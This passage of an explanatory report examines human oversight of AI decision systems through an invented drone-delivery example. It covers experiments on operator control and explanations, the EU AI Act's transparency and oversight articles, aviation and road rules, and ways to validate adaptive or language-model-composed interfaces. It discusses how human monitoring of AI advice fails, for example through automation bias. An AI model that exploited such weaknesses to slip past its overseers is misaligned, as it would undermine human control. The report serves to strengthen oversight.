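In a follow-up study, *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) tested 21 people without medical training on a similar task and varied the order of the three arrangements. A medical expert had judged which decisions complied with the ethical guidelines. Only 54% of decisions complied overall, partly because the beds ran out. Compliance was highest when the person and the agent divided the work, and second highest when the agent gave advice. When the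 agent decided alone, it complied about as often as people without any help.

Participants' ratings of their own control did not differ significantly between the arrangements, even though in one of them they made none of the decisions. A company therefore can't show that its operators have control by asking them whether they feel in control.

Van den Bosch and colleagues also asked participants whether age, gender, marital status or profession should affect who gets a bed. The answers did not predict the participants' decisions. They didn't match the agent's decisions either, although the researchers had built the agent to use them. The measure was probably too crude to detect the influence of those values, or the values carried too little weight to affect many decisions. People may still not act on the values they state in a questionnaire, which would be a problem for any method that settles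 values in advance, but these results don't show it.

Explanations had a clearer effect in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025). The study's 72 participants supervised a simulated firefighting robot that faced decisions such as whether to send firefighters into a burning building to rescue a badly injured person. The robot kept the less morally sensitive decisions and passed the others to the participant, who could take back any decision. One group got no extra information, a second saw which features of the situation had mattered most, and a third saw the possible consequences. People who saw the consequences disagreed with the robot more and took back more decisions, especially the more sensitive ones.

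This is the closest evidence that a display of who might get hurt would change what an operator does. It may have worked because the pace was slower than in the triage task, with one type of decision coming up only every two minutes. However, taking back a decision does not necessarily mean deciding well. Most of the participants were also young, highly educated people whom the researchers recruited from their university and personal contacts.

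There are few other experiments. In *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, a thesis that also used pandemic triage, participants worked with a biased agent that gave no explanations, and they did not correct for its bias. It is not known whether explanations would have helped them. All four experiments come from a small group of Dutch institutions, and none tested professional operators of drones, ships or power grids.

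### Does the explanation steer the choice?

An explanation that changes people's decisions might be informing them or pressuring them. The consequences in the firefighting experiment could have reminded participants of something they cared about, or frightened them into taking over. The number of decisions they took back can't show which happened.

Designers can't avoid steering operators by showing less, because a screen with only a recommended button steers them too. But they can use a simulator to test for the worst kind of steering, where wording changes decisions even though the facts are the same. Half of the operators could read that landing makes the patient "wait 40 minutes longer", and the other half that the supplies will arrive "in 46 minutes instead of 6". If one group lands much more often, the wording is affecting their decisions, and the company should look for a version that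 influences operators less. Designers don't need to know the right decision to run this test, and the test can't identify it.

The interface could also leave out the recommendation when the options differ mainly in who bears the risk. The triage professionals who changed their minds had deferred to the advice on a moral question, where the software had no special expertise. The *research brief on responsible design of intelligent decision support systems* from IEAI, an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, warns that relying on machines for ethical decisions could also weaken people's ability to reflect on such decisions independently over time, though this is a prediction and not a measured effect.

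### Is thirty seconds enough?

Ethical choices belong mostly in planning, because half a minute is too short to deliberate. The triage professionals skipped the explanations because they had no time, and better explanations wouldn't have given them more. Cummings notes that missile planners used to spend months choosing targets, whereas newer weapons can be redirected in flight within minutes, which leaves little time for careful thought.

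But planning can't cover everything. In the 2025 triage experiment, some participants noticed that following the guidelines for every patient would fill intensive care too early. They sent severely ill but fit patients to the ward, expecting them to survive there, and saved the intensive care beds for patients who were worse off. They broke the guidelines for individual patients in order to follow them better for the group. Similarly, the drone company's rule might not cover the ambulance parked beside the field.

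The company should therefore decide before the flight how much risk to strangers a patient's need can justify, and the operator should use the 30 seconds to check whether the case fits that rule. The screen could show "Rule: fly on below 1 in 200 if needed within 10 minutes", followed by the current figures. If something doesn't fit, the operator departs from the rule. Checking a case against a rule is a much smaller task than weighing two people's lives from scratch, and operators can practise it.

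### Should two operators see different facts?

An adaptive interface could also cause two patients in the same position to get different treatment, because the software had different estimates of their operators. If it shortens the display for a busy operator, it might hide the line about the street from that operator and not from another. If it learns that an operator usually flies on, it might stop showing the option to land.

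The 2021 triage agent adapted to each professional's own values. It gave a patient with average symptoms 2 points, then added or subtracted 0.25 for each of the professional's priorities. Patients with 2.5 points or more went to intensive care if there was a bed, and those below 1.5 went home. A 40-year-old nurse with children and average symptoms would score 2.75 and qualify for intensive care if the professional favoured people under 60, medical staff and parents. If the professional had the opposite priorities, she would score 1.25 and go home. Such an agent is unfair to patients because it follows the values of whoever is in charge.

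The best reply is that the interface should never hide who bears which risk or what the company's rule requires, in addition to the main risk figure and the command to land. The weights should come from the company's public rule, not from each operator's profile, and an operator who objects to the rule can still override it.

Lines that never disappear take time to read even when an operator is overloaded, so they have to be few and short. Whoever selects them may also choose badly. But if everyone sees the same lines, hospitals and residents can inspect them and ask the company to change them.

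## What does the law require the interface to show and allow?

Hospitals and residents can ask the drone company to show its operators who bears which risk, but EU law does not directly require this. In the EU's AI Act, Article 13 covers what people must be able to learn from a high-risk AI system, and Article 14 covers what they must be able to do to oversee it. Neither applies directly to delivery drones, because aircraft have their own safety law. But makers of some power-grid and traffic software will have to follow both from December 2027, and the officials who write AI rules for aviation and machinery have to take them into account. The drone example also helps show what the articles would require on a real screen.

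### Article 13: what the maker has to disclose

The Act divides duties between the provider, usually the company that develops a system, and the deployer, the company that uses it. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". For the drone, the deployer is the delivery company, not the person at the console. Much of the article is about the instructions for use, so a provider could put most of the required information in a manual.

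The instructions have to be "concise, complete, correct and clear", although a complete account of a drone's planner would be hard to keep concise. They must state how accurate the system was in tests and which known circumstances could affect its accuracy. For the drone, this would include a warning that the risk estimate is less reliable for worn rotors. The instructions must also describe the oversight measures and any changes to the system that the provider decided in advance. Those changes would include planned learning by a display after it is sold. It is less clear whether they include switching between two fixed layouts, since a provider could call that normal operation.

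Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". If the software has no such ability, there may be nothing to describe, so the article does not plainly require an explanation on the screen. Nor does it explicitly require an explanation to reflect how the system actually reached its output. A regulator could still argue that nobody can interpret "Fly on" properly if the screen gives the patient's delay as the reason when a company penalty for lateness was the deciding factor.

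### Article 14: what the operator must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, so an annual audit would not be enough. The article doesn't define "effectively".

Oversight is meant to reduce risks, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Overseers therefore have to manage the risks that engineers could not remove, much like the leftover work that Bainbridge warned about. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, such as a thrust gauge, or specify measures for the deployer to implement, such as a limit on how many drones one operator supervises. Together, these measures must give the overseer five abilities, each "as appropriate and proportionate".

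The overseer must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. The drone's planner considers only listed landing sites, a limitation that a line of text can convey. A graph is better for showing an anomaly such as a rotor that produces too little thrust for its power. The article sets no time limit for noticing anomalies, so an operator may spot the weak rotor after the drone has passed the field, too late to use it.

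The overseer must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The requirement does not extend to resisting the bias, so a permanent banner reading "You may be relying on this advice too much" would arguably comply, though operators would probably stop noticing it within a week. It would be more useful to include wrong recommendations in simulator training and show operators how many they accepted.

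The operator must also be able to "correctly interpret" the output. For the drone, the screen has to make clear that 1 in 500 is the chance of a fall on the busy street during this flight, and that the chance could be as high as 1 in 100. The article mentions the available interpretation tools, but only as an example of what to take into account. It does not ban opaque models or set a standard for the tools, so a provider might try to show compliance with a heat map of the kind that failed the tests by Adebayo and colleagues.

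The article's strongest wording is that operators must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any particular situation. The command to land must therefore work in every layout of an adaptive screen. But some software acts faster than anyone can react, so operators can't disregard its output and perhaps can't reverse it. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" presumably leaves room for such systems, though how much is unclear. The article also doesn't deal with pressure from outside the interface. For example, operators may be afraid to override the system if their company counts overrides against them.

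Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene, or to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". A factory robot can often do this by standing still, but a drone that cuts its motors falls, so its stop button has to make it land at the nearest reachable site. The operator needs to see in advance when no site will be within reach, because the drone then has no safe state left. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the crew's switch stopped the software but did not make the aircraft safe.

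None of these rules requires an interface to adapt. A fixed screen can comply, and so can an adaptive one if the operator keeps all five abilities whenever the screen changes.

Technical standards may eventually fill these gaps. The law presumes that a provider complies if it follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially referenced. A standard on oversight could therefore settle in practice what "effectively" means for most providers. But according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), only three draft standards were open for comment in May 2026, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management. Most of the others were still in preparation. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has its own guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

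### Which systems the two articles reach

Annex III of the Act lists uses that can make a system high-risk. RTR, the Austrian telecoms regulator, explains that point 2 covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Articles 13 and 14 apply to these systems from 2 December 2027.

A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* says the AI must be a safety component or a product covered by one of the safety laws in Annex I, and the product must need an assessment by an outside body. The high-risk rules for these systems apply from 2 August 2028. Articles 13 and 14 apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. Section B lists the laws on vehicles, aircraft, marine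 equipment and trains, where the requirements reach makers only through later rules for each sector. The aviation entry expressly includes drones and the equipment for controlling them remotely, so the invented operator's console belongs in Section B.

The dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026 and also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software that serves only non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency or convenience no longer counts, but software whose failure would endanger health and safety does. An explanation display should therefore count if operators depend on it to see a risk, even if its maker calls it user assistance, because a fault that hides the risk puts people in danger.

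The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples that make an odd distinction between software that is high-risk and software that is not. Software that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution or shutdown. Software that warns a grid control centre of a coming outage is not high-risk, because it is one precaution among several and the operator decides what to do. Software that finds anomalies for a human operator to check is not high-risk either. It is hard to see how a maker could reliably tell these cases apart.

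The Commission reasons that a wrong prediction of an outage does not cause one. This is true of false alarms, but it overlooks missed warnings. After some years of reliable warnings, operators may stop looking for the signs themselves, and a missed warning could then matter a great deal. The tool remains inessential only if operators keep looking for those signs as they would without it.

Several of the grid examples also rely on the operator's presence to treat a system as not high-risk. This is in tension with the Commission's general approach in the draft guidelines, under which, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, human involvement does not remove a system's high-risk status. If the examples stand, Article 14 will not cover many of the advisory screens for which explanations matter most. They may not stand, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk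 AI general principles* (2026) is not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A company that puts a high-risk system into service before the rules apply has to comply only if the system's design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private grid company could therefore install a control-room system in 2027 and run it for many years without meeting Article 14.

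### Machinery and the duty to say why

Machinery was in Section A until Regulation 2026/1744 moved it to Section B. The Commission must now write AI requirements into machinery law through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that Parliament or the member states' governments can block. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

industriAll Europe, a federation of trade unions in mining, manufacturing and energy, called the political deal behind the move "a dangerous turning point". Its main objection is that Section A automatically subjects high-risk products to the Act's strictest obligations, while Section B leaves workers with weaker and more fragmented protection. It also sees a pattern. When the EU negotiated its new machinery law in 2023, the number of machine categories that need an outside assessment fell from 25 to six.

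The argument for the move is that manufacturers should not have to prove the same thing twice. Without it, a robot's collision-avoidance system could have needed one assessment under the AI Act and another as part of the whole machine. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by a French body that works on occupational risks, says the aim is to reorganise the obligations without abolishing them, and that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

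The aim of avoiding duplicate paperwork is reasonable but doesn't fully justify moving machinery out of Section A. The recitals of Regulation 2026/1744 state in one place that the AI Act complements the product laws "without duplicating them", and in another that applying it alongside machinery law might lead to overlaps. The same regulation also created a narrower remedy that could have applied to machinery if it had stayed in Section A. It lets the Commission limit a requirement if the product's own law already gives equal protection.

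The unions' fear of a gap looks weaker on timing, because the Act's rules for products would not have applied before August 2028 anyway, so no time is lost if the Commission meets its deadline. The content of the rules is more worrying. The Commission has to carry over the requirements for the systems themselves, including Articles 13 and 14, but it does not have to carry over Article 26, which obliges deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. General workplace-safety law still requires employers to train their workers, but it wasn't written for AI oversight.

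The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), contains a more direct duty to explain than either article. It applies from 20 January 2027. Certifico, an Italian publisher on product safety, reproduces the relevant part of Annex III, section 1.1.6. One of the ergonomic principles listed there is that certain machines should communicate their planned actions to operators comprehensibly, "such as what it is going to do and why".

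The duty covers only machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work at different levels of autonomy, and it applies only "where relevant". A robot that follows fixed rules may fall outside it, although its reasons would be the easiest to display. The duty also concerns planned actions, so a warehouse robot might have to announce "Turning left to avoid the person by the door" but not explain a collision afterwards. The message has to be comprehensible, but there is no stated requirement that it be faithful.

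Section 1.1.6 also requires makers to adapt the interface to the "foreseeable characteristics of the operators". This means designing for the people who will use the machine, for example with large buttons for workers in gloves. It does not require software that tracks an operator's pulse and rearranges the screen. Another item on the list is to avoid monitoring that needs long concentration. This requirement fits the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited, but it is hard to meet in any machine that mostly runs itself.

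### The people affected have fewer rights than the operator

The patient and the people in the street might also want to know why the drone flew on. When a deployer uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly affects someone, the European Commission's *Article 86* gives that person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

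But the right covers only systems in Annex III, and it excludes point 2, critical infrastructure. Someone whose heating fails after a grid operator follows bad advice cannot use it. Neither can the people under the drone, because aircraft come under Annex I. There is a practical case for excluding infrastructure, since one decision about a power line can affect a million people, none of whom the operator considered individually. For these systems, the explanation on the operator's screen may therefore be the only one the Act secures, and the operator is usually not the person at risk.

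### Aviation asks for reasons, road rules set numbers

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has given the most detailed description of what an explanation should be like. Its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. It separates "operational explainability", which serves the pilot or controller during the work, from the explanations that engineers and investigators need. Under the guidance, an operational explanation should be understandable, reliable and relevant, and should give the right amount of detail at the right time.

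EASA turns this into objectives for the company seeking approval. The company should first identify which outputs need an explanation. It should then match the level of detail to the task, the situation and the user's expertise, and the timing to the urgency. Users should be able to ask for more detail, and the company should ensure that the explanations are valid. For the rotor alarm, this suggests showing one line immediately and the planner's calculation when the operator presses a button. The validity objective comes closer to requiring faithfulness than anything in Articles 13 and 14.

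However, the paper is guidance and sets no thresholds for passing. EASA proposed its first formal specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and rules for particular parts of aviation are to follow. Regulation 2026/1744 extends the list of aviation rules in which regulators must take the AI Act's requirements into account, but the existing aviation authorities stay in charge and the existing approval procedures still apply.

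The UN's road vehicle rules are much more precise, but they require little explanation of why the system acts as it does. UN Regulation No. 157 (2021) covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself within a motorway lane. When the system reaches its limits, it issues a "transition demand", a request for the driver to take over. The warning must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts to stop by itself, normally at least ten seconds after the request. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the rule now allows, the car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds.

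The regulation also requires the car to monitor the driver. Within the last 30 seconds, the car must have detected at least two separate signs that the driver is available, such as eye movement or use of the controls. If it hasn't, it warns the driver, and after no more than 15 seconds of warning it demands a takeover. Any film or game on the car's built-in display must stop when the demand begins. These rules legally require an adaptive interface, and the requirement is sensible because it is simple and the change never removes safety information. But the regulation does not require the car to explain why it is demanding a takeover.

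In January 2026 a UN working party approved a broader draft regulation for automated driving. The draft relies less on fixed numbers of this kind and more on a safety case, in which the maker sets out evidence that the vehicle is safe.

| | Duty to inform | Duty to permit intervention | Duty to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 (from December 2027 for infrastructure) | Limits, accuracy and help with interpreting the output | Override in any situation; stop in a safe state | None for the screen; oversight must suit the risk and context |
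| Machinery Regulation (from January 2027) | Planned actions and reasons, for some self-evolving machines | Stop controls; AI oversight rules due by August 2028 | Fit the interface to foreseeable operators |
| EASA concept paper (guidance) | Valid explanations with suitable detail and timing | User can override the system | Detail on request; customisation where available |
| UN Regulation No. 157 (in force) | System status and takeover requests, without reasons | Driver can take over by steering or braking | Escalate warnings, monitor the driver, stop entertainment |

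The drone operator would benefit from both the aviation guidance, which would put the reason on the screen, and a rule like the UN's, which would guarantee a minimum time to act on it.

### Can people do what the law assumes?

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, thinks that laws like Article 14 wrongly assume people can provide the oversight required of them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that prescribe some form of human oversight, and he argues from the evidence that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. He also argues that the policies can do harm, because they make a faulty system look acceptable and shift responsibility to the person watching it.

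Green wrote about government decisions such as those on welfare and bail, where officials usually have far longer than 30 seconds, so the objection is stronger for the drone. The objection also has support outside academia. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, complains that the Act relies on oversight without evidence that it works. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, one practitioner points out that people don't always judge AI decisions well, partly because they can't see how the model reached them.

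The experiments give only limited support for the idea that a better explanation would solve that last problem. In the 2024 vehicle experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, students who could see the adviser's calculations still accepted about a quarter of its wrong recommendations. A regulator could not tell from Article 14 whether that rate is low enough.

The best reply to Green is that a duty can be specific enough to test whether people can meet it. The UN's ten seconds is an example, because regulators can argue about whether ten is the right number, which they can't do with a word like "effectively". In a meta-analysis of 129 studies of takeovers from automated driving, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) found an average takeover time of just under three seconds, although the averages in individual experiments ranged from less than one second to almost twenty. Ten seconds is therefore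 enough in most of the situations researchers have tried, but not all, and taking hold of the wheel is easier than understanding the traffic.

A comparable rule for the drone might require trained operators in a simulator to refuse at least 90% of dangerously wrong recommendations within 30 seconds. The students in the vehicle experiment would have failed this test. Professional operators might do better, but the company would have to show that before flying the drone over a town. Testing has limits, because operators in a simulator expect trouble, and there is no pass mark for how much risk people on a street should bear for one patient.

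This reply is a large concession to Green, who himself proposes that agencies should have to produce evidence that people can do the oversight before relying on it. His objection seems right about Article 14 as it now reads, but weaker against a rule that sets a standard and accepts the result. If operators fail the test, the maker shouldn't be able to count them as a safeguard. The drone would then need a safe default, such as landing in the field unless somebody approves the flight in time. The patient would bear the consequences of that default whenever an operator was slow, so the company would have to defend it to the hospital as well as to the regulator.

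## How can a maker show that a changing interface is safe to use?

If operators in a simulator refuse 90% of dangerously wrong advice, the result applies to the screen they saw. A regulator can rely on it only if operators on real flights see much the same screen. An adaptive interface may show them a different one, so the maker has to test many screens or limit how much the screen can change.

### How makers test a fixed interface

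The process for checking nuclear control rooms is a good model, and the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes it in its review guidance, NUREG-0711. The maker first checks that the displays and controls support every task, that none is unnecessary, and that all follow human-factors guidelines. "Integrated system validation" then tests the hardware, software, procedures and people together to find out whether they can run the plant safely.

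A control room can have thousands of displays and controls, so the NRC lets the maker test a sample of situations. The sample must include failures of the displays themselves, sudden jumps in workload after a quiet period, and situations designed to cause mistakes, to see whether people recover. The maker must not fill it with scenarios that are familiar, easy to run or expected to end well. One hard case the NRC gives is a ruptured steam generator tube when some radiation monitors have failed. The main sign of the rupture is then missing, and the other signs are slight changes in pressure and water level that could have other causes.

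Each scenario has a script that fixes the starting conditions, the failures, the staffing and what people outside the control room will say on the telephone. A maker can submit the scenarios, measures and pass criteria to the NRC before running the tests, which prevents the maker from choosing criteria to fit the results. The NRC also accepts a finished report without this earlier submission, but that gives less protection against criteria chosen to fit the results.

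The participants should resemble the people who will do the job. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) describes the aim as making devices safe and effective for the "intended users, uses and use environments". For the drone, the participants should be working operators with a whole fleet to watch, some of them late in a night shift. The engineers who built the planner would be poor substitutes because they already know what it leaves out.

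### Why a changing screen multiplies the work

Suppose the software can show or hide each of six items on the drone display: the thrust gauge, the landing map, the explanation, the wind panel, the camera image and the healthy drones. That gives 2⁶ = 64 configurations.

Suppose the maker wants to show that operators misread the display in fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of no failures in n trials would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 trials. So 3,000 trials without a failure support the claim with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the number of trials is roughly three divided by the failure rate. If one trial fails, the maker needs about 4,700 trials in total.

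Testing each configuration separately would take 64 × 3,000 = 192,000 trials. At five minutes each, that is 16,000 hours in the simulator. Finding participants would be even harder, because operators who have faced several rotor emergencies will expect the next one. If each operator can do ten useful trials, the maker would need 19,200 operators.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that each has the same chance of failure, that the simulated emergencies resemble real ones, and that the testers notice every failure. Independence is especially doubtful, since the maker learns less from ten trials with one operator than from one trial with each of ten operators. The 192,000 figure also assumes that results for one configuration provide no evidence about the others. That is too pessimistic, because hiding the wind panel probably doesn't stop anyone from finding the landing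 command.

A maker could instead spread 3,000 trials across all 64 configurations, or about 47 each. If none failed, this would support a claim about the average failure rate for that mix. But for any single configuration, 47 trials without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about 6%. The emergency screen could therefore fail at 60 times the target rate without failing once in the test.

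Switching between configurations adds to the problem, because there are 64 × 63 = 4,032 possible switches and an operator could be reading the screen during any of them.

### Limiting what can change

The simplest remedy is to approve a small set of layouts, such as one for routine flight, one for emergencies and one as a fallback. Three layouts need 9,000 trials by the same standard and have only six possible switches between them. An operator with an unusual problem gets a screen designed for typical problems, but this is probably a small loss because adaptive displays have not yet clearly outperformed good fixed ones.

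The maker can also keep the essential items, such as the risk figure and the command to land, in the same place in every layout. Test results for these items in one layout are then more likely to apply to the others, although new clutter around them can still distract operators.

Engineers can check the switching rules with a model checker, which examines every state the rules allow. Suppose one rule moves the risk figure into the wind panel in strong gusts, and another hides the wind panel when the operator is busy. Together, these rules hide the risk figure from a busy operator whose drone is in strong gusts, even though each rule sounds sensible on its own. The model checker would find this combination, which testers might never try.

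Checking the switching rules costs much less than testing with people, but it proves only that the rules keep an essential figure on the screen. It can't show that anyone reads the figure, and the software that draws the screen may still contain a bug. If the display learns what to highlight, there may be no written rules to check, but engineers can add a fixed filter that blocks any screen without the essential items and check that filter instead.

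A fallback display takes over when the sensors disagree or the adaptation software fails. The NRC expects training to prepare operators for degraded displays and for a smooth move to backup systems, so the fallback requires practice as well as testing. Using the routine layout as the fallback would reduce both, provided that it works in an emergency.

Updates require new tests. For a modified control room, the NRC lets the maker concentrate on the tasks that the change affects, but the maker also has to look for negative transfer, where habits from the old interface cause mistakes on the new one. This could happen if an update swapped the drone's "land" and "fly on" buttons. It is harder to tell which tasks an update affects with an adaptive display, because changing one workload threshold can change when every layout appears. The maker can rerun the automatic checks after every update, but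 it can't bring in hundreds of operators every two weeks, so the display has to change less often than most software does.

### When a language model composes the screen

In a generative interface, a language model writes or arranges part of the display while the operator is using it. If the model can write anything, the maker can't list every possible screen, let alone test each one.

*When Interfaces Adapt* (Öberg, 2026) proposes six principles for adaptive interfaces in process industries such as oil and gas. For example, the interface should change only within fixed regions of the screen, and make fewer changes when time is short or the system is uncertain. The operator should be able to see why something changed and override it. One interviewee compared a display that changes with the context to somebody moving the folders on a computer desktop. Another warned that when operators have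 little time to react, adaptation gives them one more thing to track.

This master's thesis offers design ideas rather than evidence of safety. Its abstract refers to interviews with eight operators, but its table of participants lists only one operator and one operator leader, alongside designers, managers and other specialists. Six designers tried three of the principles in a ten-minute sketching exercise. The example screens are static pictures, and no operator used a working version.

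The amount of freedom the model has determines what the maker can still test. If the model only chooses which of the six items to show, there are still 64 configurations, and a filter can reject those the maker hasn't approved. If it chooses from 20 approved sentences, testers can check whether operators understand each one, and software can check whether the chosen sentence matches the flight data.

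If the model writes its own sentences, the maker can run it on thousands of recorded emergencies and automatically check that the risk figure appears and is correct. The result applies only to that version of the model and that kind of emergency, and it doesn't show that operators will understand a sentence nobody has seen before. Öberg suggests giving the model access to approved documents, so that operators can trace its advice to a source. This helps when operators have time to check the source, but the drone operator has 30 seconds.

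For the rotor emergency, the model should therefore choose only from approved text, shown in a space reserved for it. Text the model writes itself is better suited to tasks such as shift summaries, because the next operator has time to question them.

### Grading transparency for different people

A maker may also want to show that its interface is transparent. IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, defines separate transparency levels, from 0 to 5, for users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A system can therefore be transparent to one group but not to another.

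*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard with levels of transparency. For users, level 1 requires a manual and level 2 requires interactive training. At level 3, users must also be able to ask for a short explanation of what the system has just done, and at level 4 they must be able to ask what it would do in other situations. At level 5, the system explains itself continuously and adapts the explanation to the user and the context.

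With a manual, interactive training and a "why?" button, the drone interface would reach about level 3 for its operator. The line saying that the planner would recommend landing above a risk of 1 in 400 answers one "what if" question, but level 4 needs more. For the public, the console alone gets 0 because people in the street can't see it, so the company would have to inform them in some other way.

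Displays with continuous, adaptive explanations get the top grade for users, but they are also the hardest to validate. A maker that adds such explanations to raise its grade may find it harder to show that operators can use the display safely. The grades can help a maker find a group it has forgotten, but they don't measure whether anyone makes better decisions.

### An assurance case for one claim

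An assurance case is a document that states a claim, gives the argument for it and lists the evidence. In *Rights-Based AI in Cyber–Physical Systems*, Niazi, Hassani and Lee (2026) propose one for public-sector AI, such as systems used in policing and welfare. Their version also states the assumptions and names "control points", the places in the system where somebody must enforce a constraint.

Suppose that on another flight, the planner recommends landing in a field where children are playing. A short assurance case for the claim that operators refuse wrong landing advice might read:

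- **Claim:** Trained operators refuse at least 90% of wrong landing advice within 30 seconds.
- **Assumptions:** The errors in the test resemble those on real flights, and operators supervise no more drones than they did in the test.
- **Argument:** Operators can refuse wrong advice if they can see evidence against it, recognise what it means and give a command that works.
- **Evidence on the display:** A model checker finds no approved layout without the camera image or the command to refuse.
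- **Evidence on the operators:** In each layout, 100 operators receive one wrong recommendation among many right ones, and no more than four accept it. They also accept at least 85% of the right advice.
- **Control point:** The software blocks any layout that the maker has not tested.

The limit of four comes from the same kind of calculation as the rule of three. If operators really accepted 10% of wrong advice, the chance of four or fewer acceptances in 100 trials would be only about 2%. The maker needs far fewer trials to demonstrate 90% than 99.9%, but 90% is also much less safe, so the planner itself must rarely give wrong advice. Without the condition about right advice, an operator who refused everything would pass.

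The first assumption is the easiest to challenge. If the children are in plain view in every test, the result is weak evidence of safety in a field with a ditch hidden in the grass. Niazi and colleagues also point out that evidence about machine learning goes out of date as conditions change, so the maker must keep renewing it.

Assurance cases can also become paperwork that confirms what everyone already believes. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found serious errors in the aircraft's safety case and a widespread assumption among those involved that the Nimrod was safe anyway. A reviewer who doesn't work for the maker and tries to refute each claim provides some protection against this.

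The maker should not use trust ratings as evidence that the interface is safe. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways oversight can reduce harm: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and achieving a better result together than either the person or the system would alone. A trust rating measures none of these. In the vehicle experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, more transparency increased trust but did not help people refuse wrong advice. An average trust score of 8 out of 10 might be reasonable for an excellent planner but dangerous for a poor one. Very low scores can still be a sign that operators may ignore good advice.

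### What only appears after months of use

Even a good simulator test usually lasts hours or days, but operators may use the interface for years. Two studies of people overseeing AI in education suggest what a short test can miss.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI that graded student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most of them started regrading everything, although they later agreed that this was inefficient. One said the format of the answers had brought back old grading habits. When the participants designed their own interfaces, two of the four groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests so that users would not feel they had to grade each one.

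The participants also wanted to understand the AI, contribute something meaningful and talk to other overseers. These sessions were too short to show whether these needs matter over time, but they suggested what to look for.

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) then followed eight university tutors for three months. The tutors reviewed conversations between a chatbot and students on a statistics course, and wrote feedback on at least five a week. They found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. Between weeks 5 and 9, only one tutor's ratings clearly showed a growing sense of competence with practice.

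In week 9 the researchers added features such as a filter for choosing conversations and a page for sharing them with other tutors. They also used the tutors' feedback to revise the chatbot's instructions. Afterwards, all but one tutor felt more competent, though the tutors still doubted that their work had much effect. Because the interface and the chatbot changed together, we can't tell from the study which change helped.

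Some tutors used the new features in ways the designers hadn't intended. One gave feedback on the chatbot's mistakes in the box meant for messages to students. Before the sharing page existed, tutors had already been sharing anonymised conversations through private channels. A drone operator might similarly keep a paper list of unreliable landing sites, which would help until it went out of date. A one-day test would probably miss such a workaround.

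The tutors also gave contradictory feedback because nobody had decided exactly how the chatbot should behave. The researchers conclude that an interface can show such disagreements but can't supply the missing standard. For the drone, that standard is the company's rule on acceptable risk. Until the company sets this rule, nobody can test whether operators apply it consistently.

The stakes were much lower than in the rotor case because the tutors read conversations afterwards and nobody was in physical danger. The tutors had only about three weeks with the new features, and the study recorded how they felt about the work, not how many chatbot errors they missed. The study is therefore better evidence that boredom and workarounds can develop than that they make oversight less safe.

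To find out whether they do, the drone company could give its operators short simulator sessions during ordinary shifts after one, three and six months, with occasional wrong advice in each session. It should compare the percentage of wrong advice they refuse with the percentage in the original test. If that figure has fallen below 90%, the claim in the assurance case no longer holds, even if the software hasn't changed.

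## What must be recorded to reconstruct a decision afterwards?

If the drone fell on the busy street, investigators could learn from simulator results how operators usually handle such an emergency, but they would need a decision record to find out what happened on that flight. Recorders in today's aircraft and cars store a lot about what the machine did and much less about what it displayed to the person in charge.

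### What existing recorders keep

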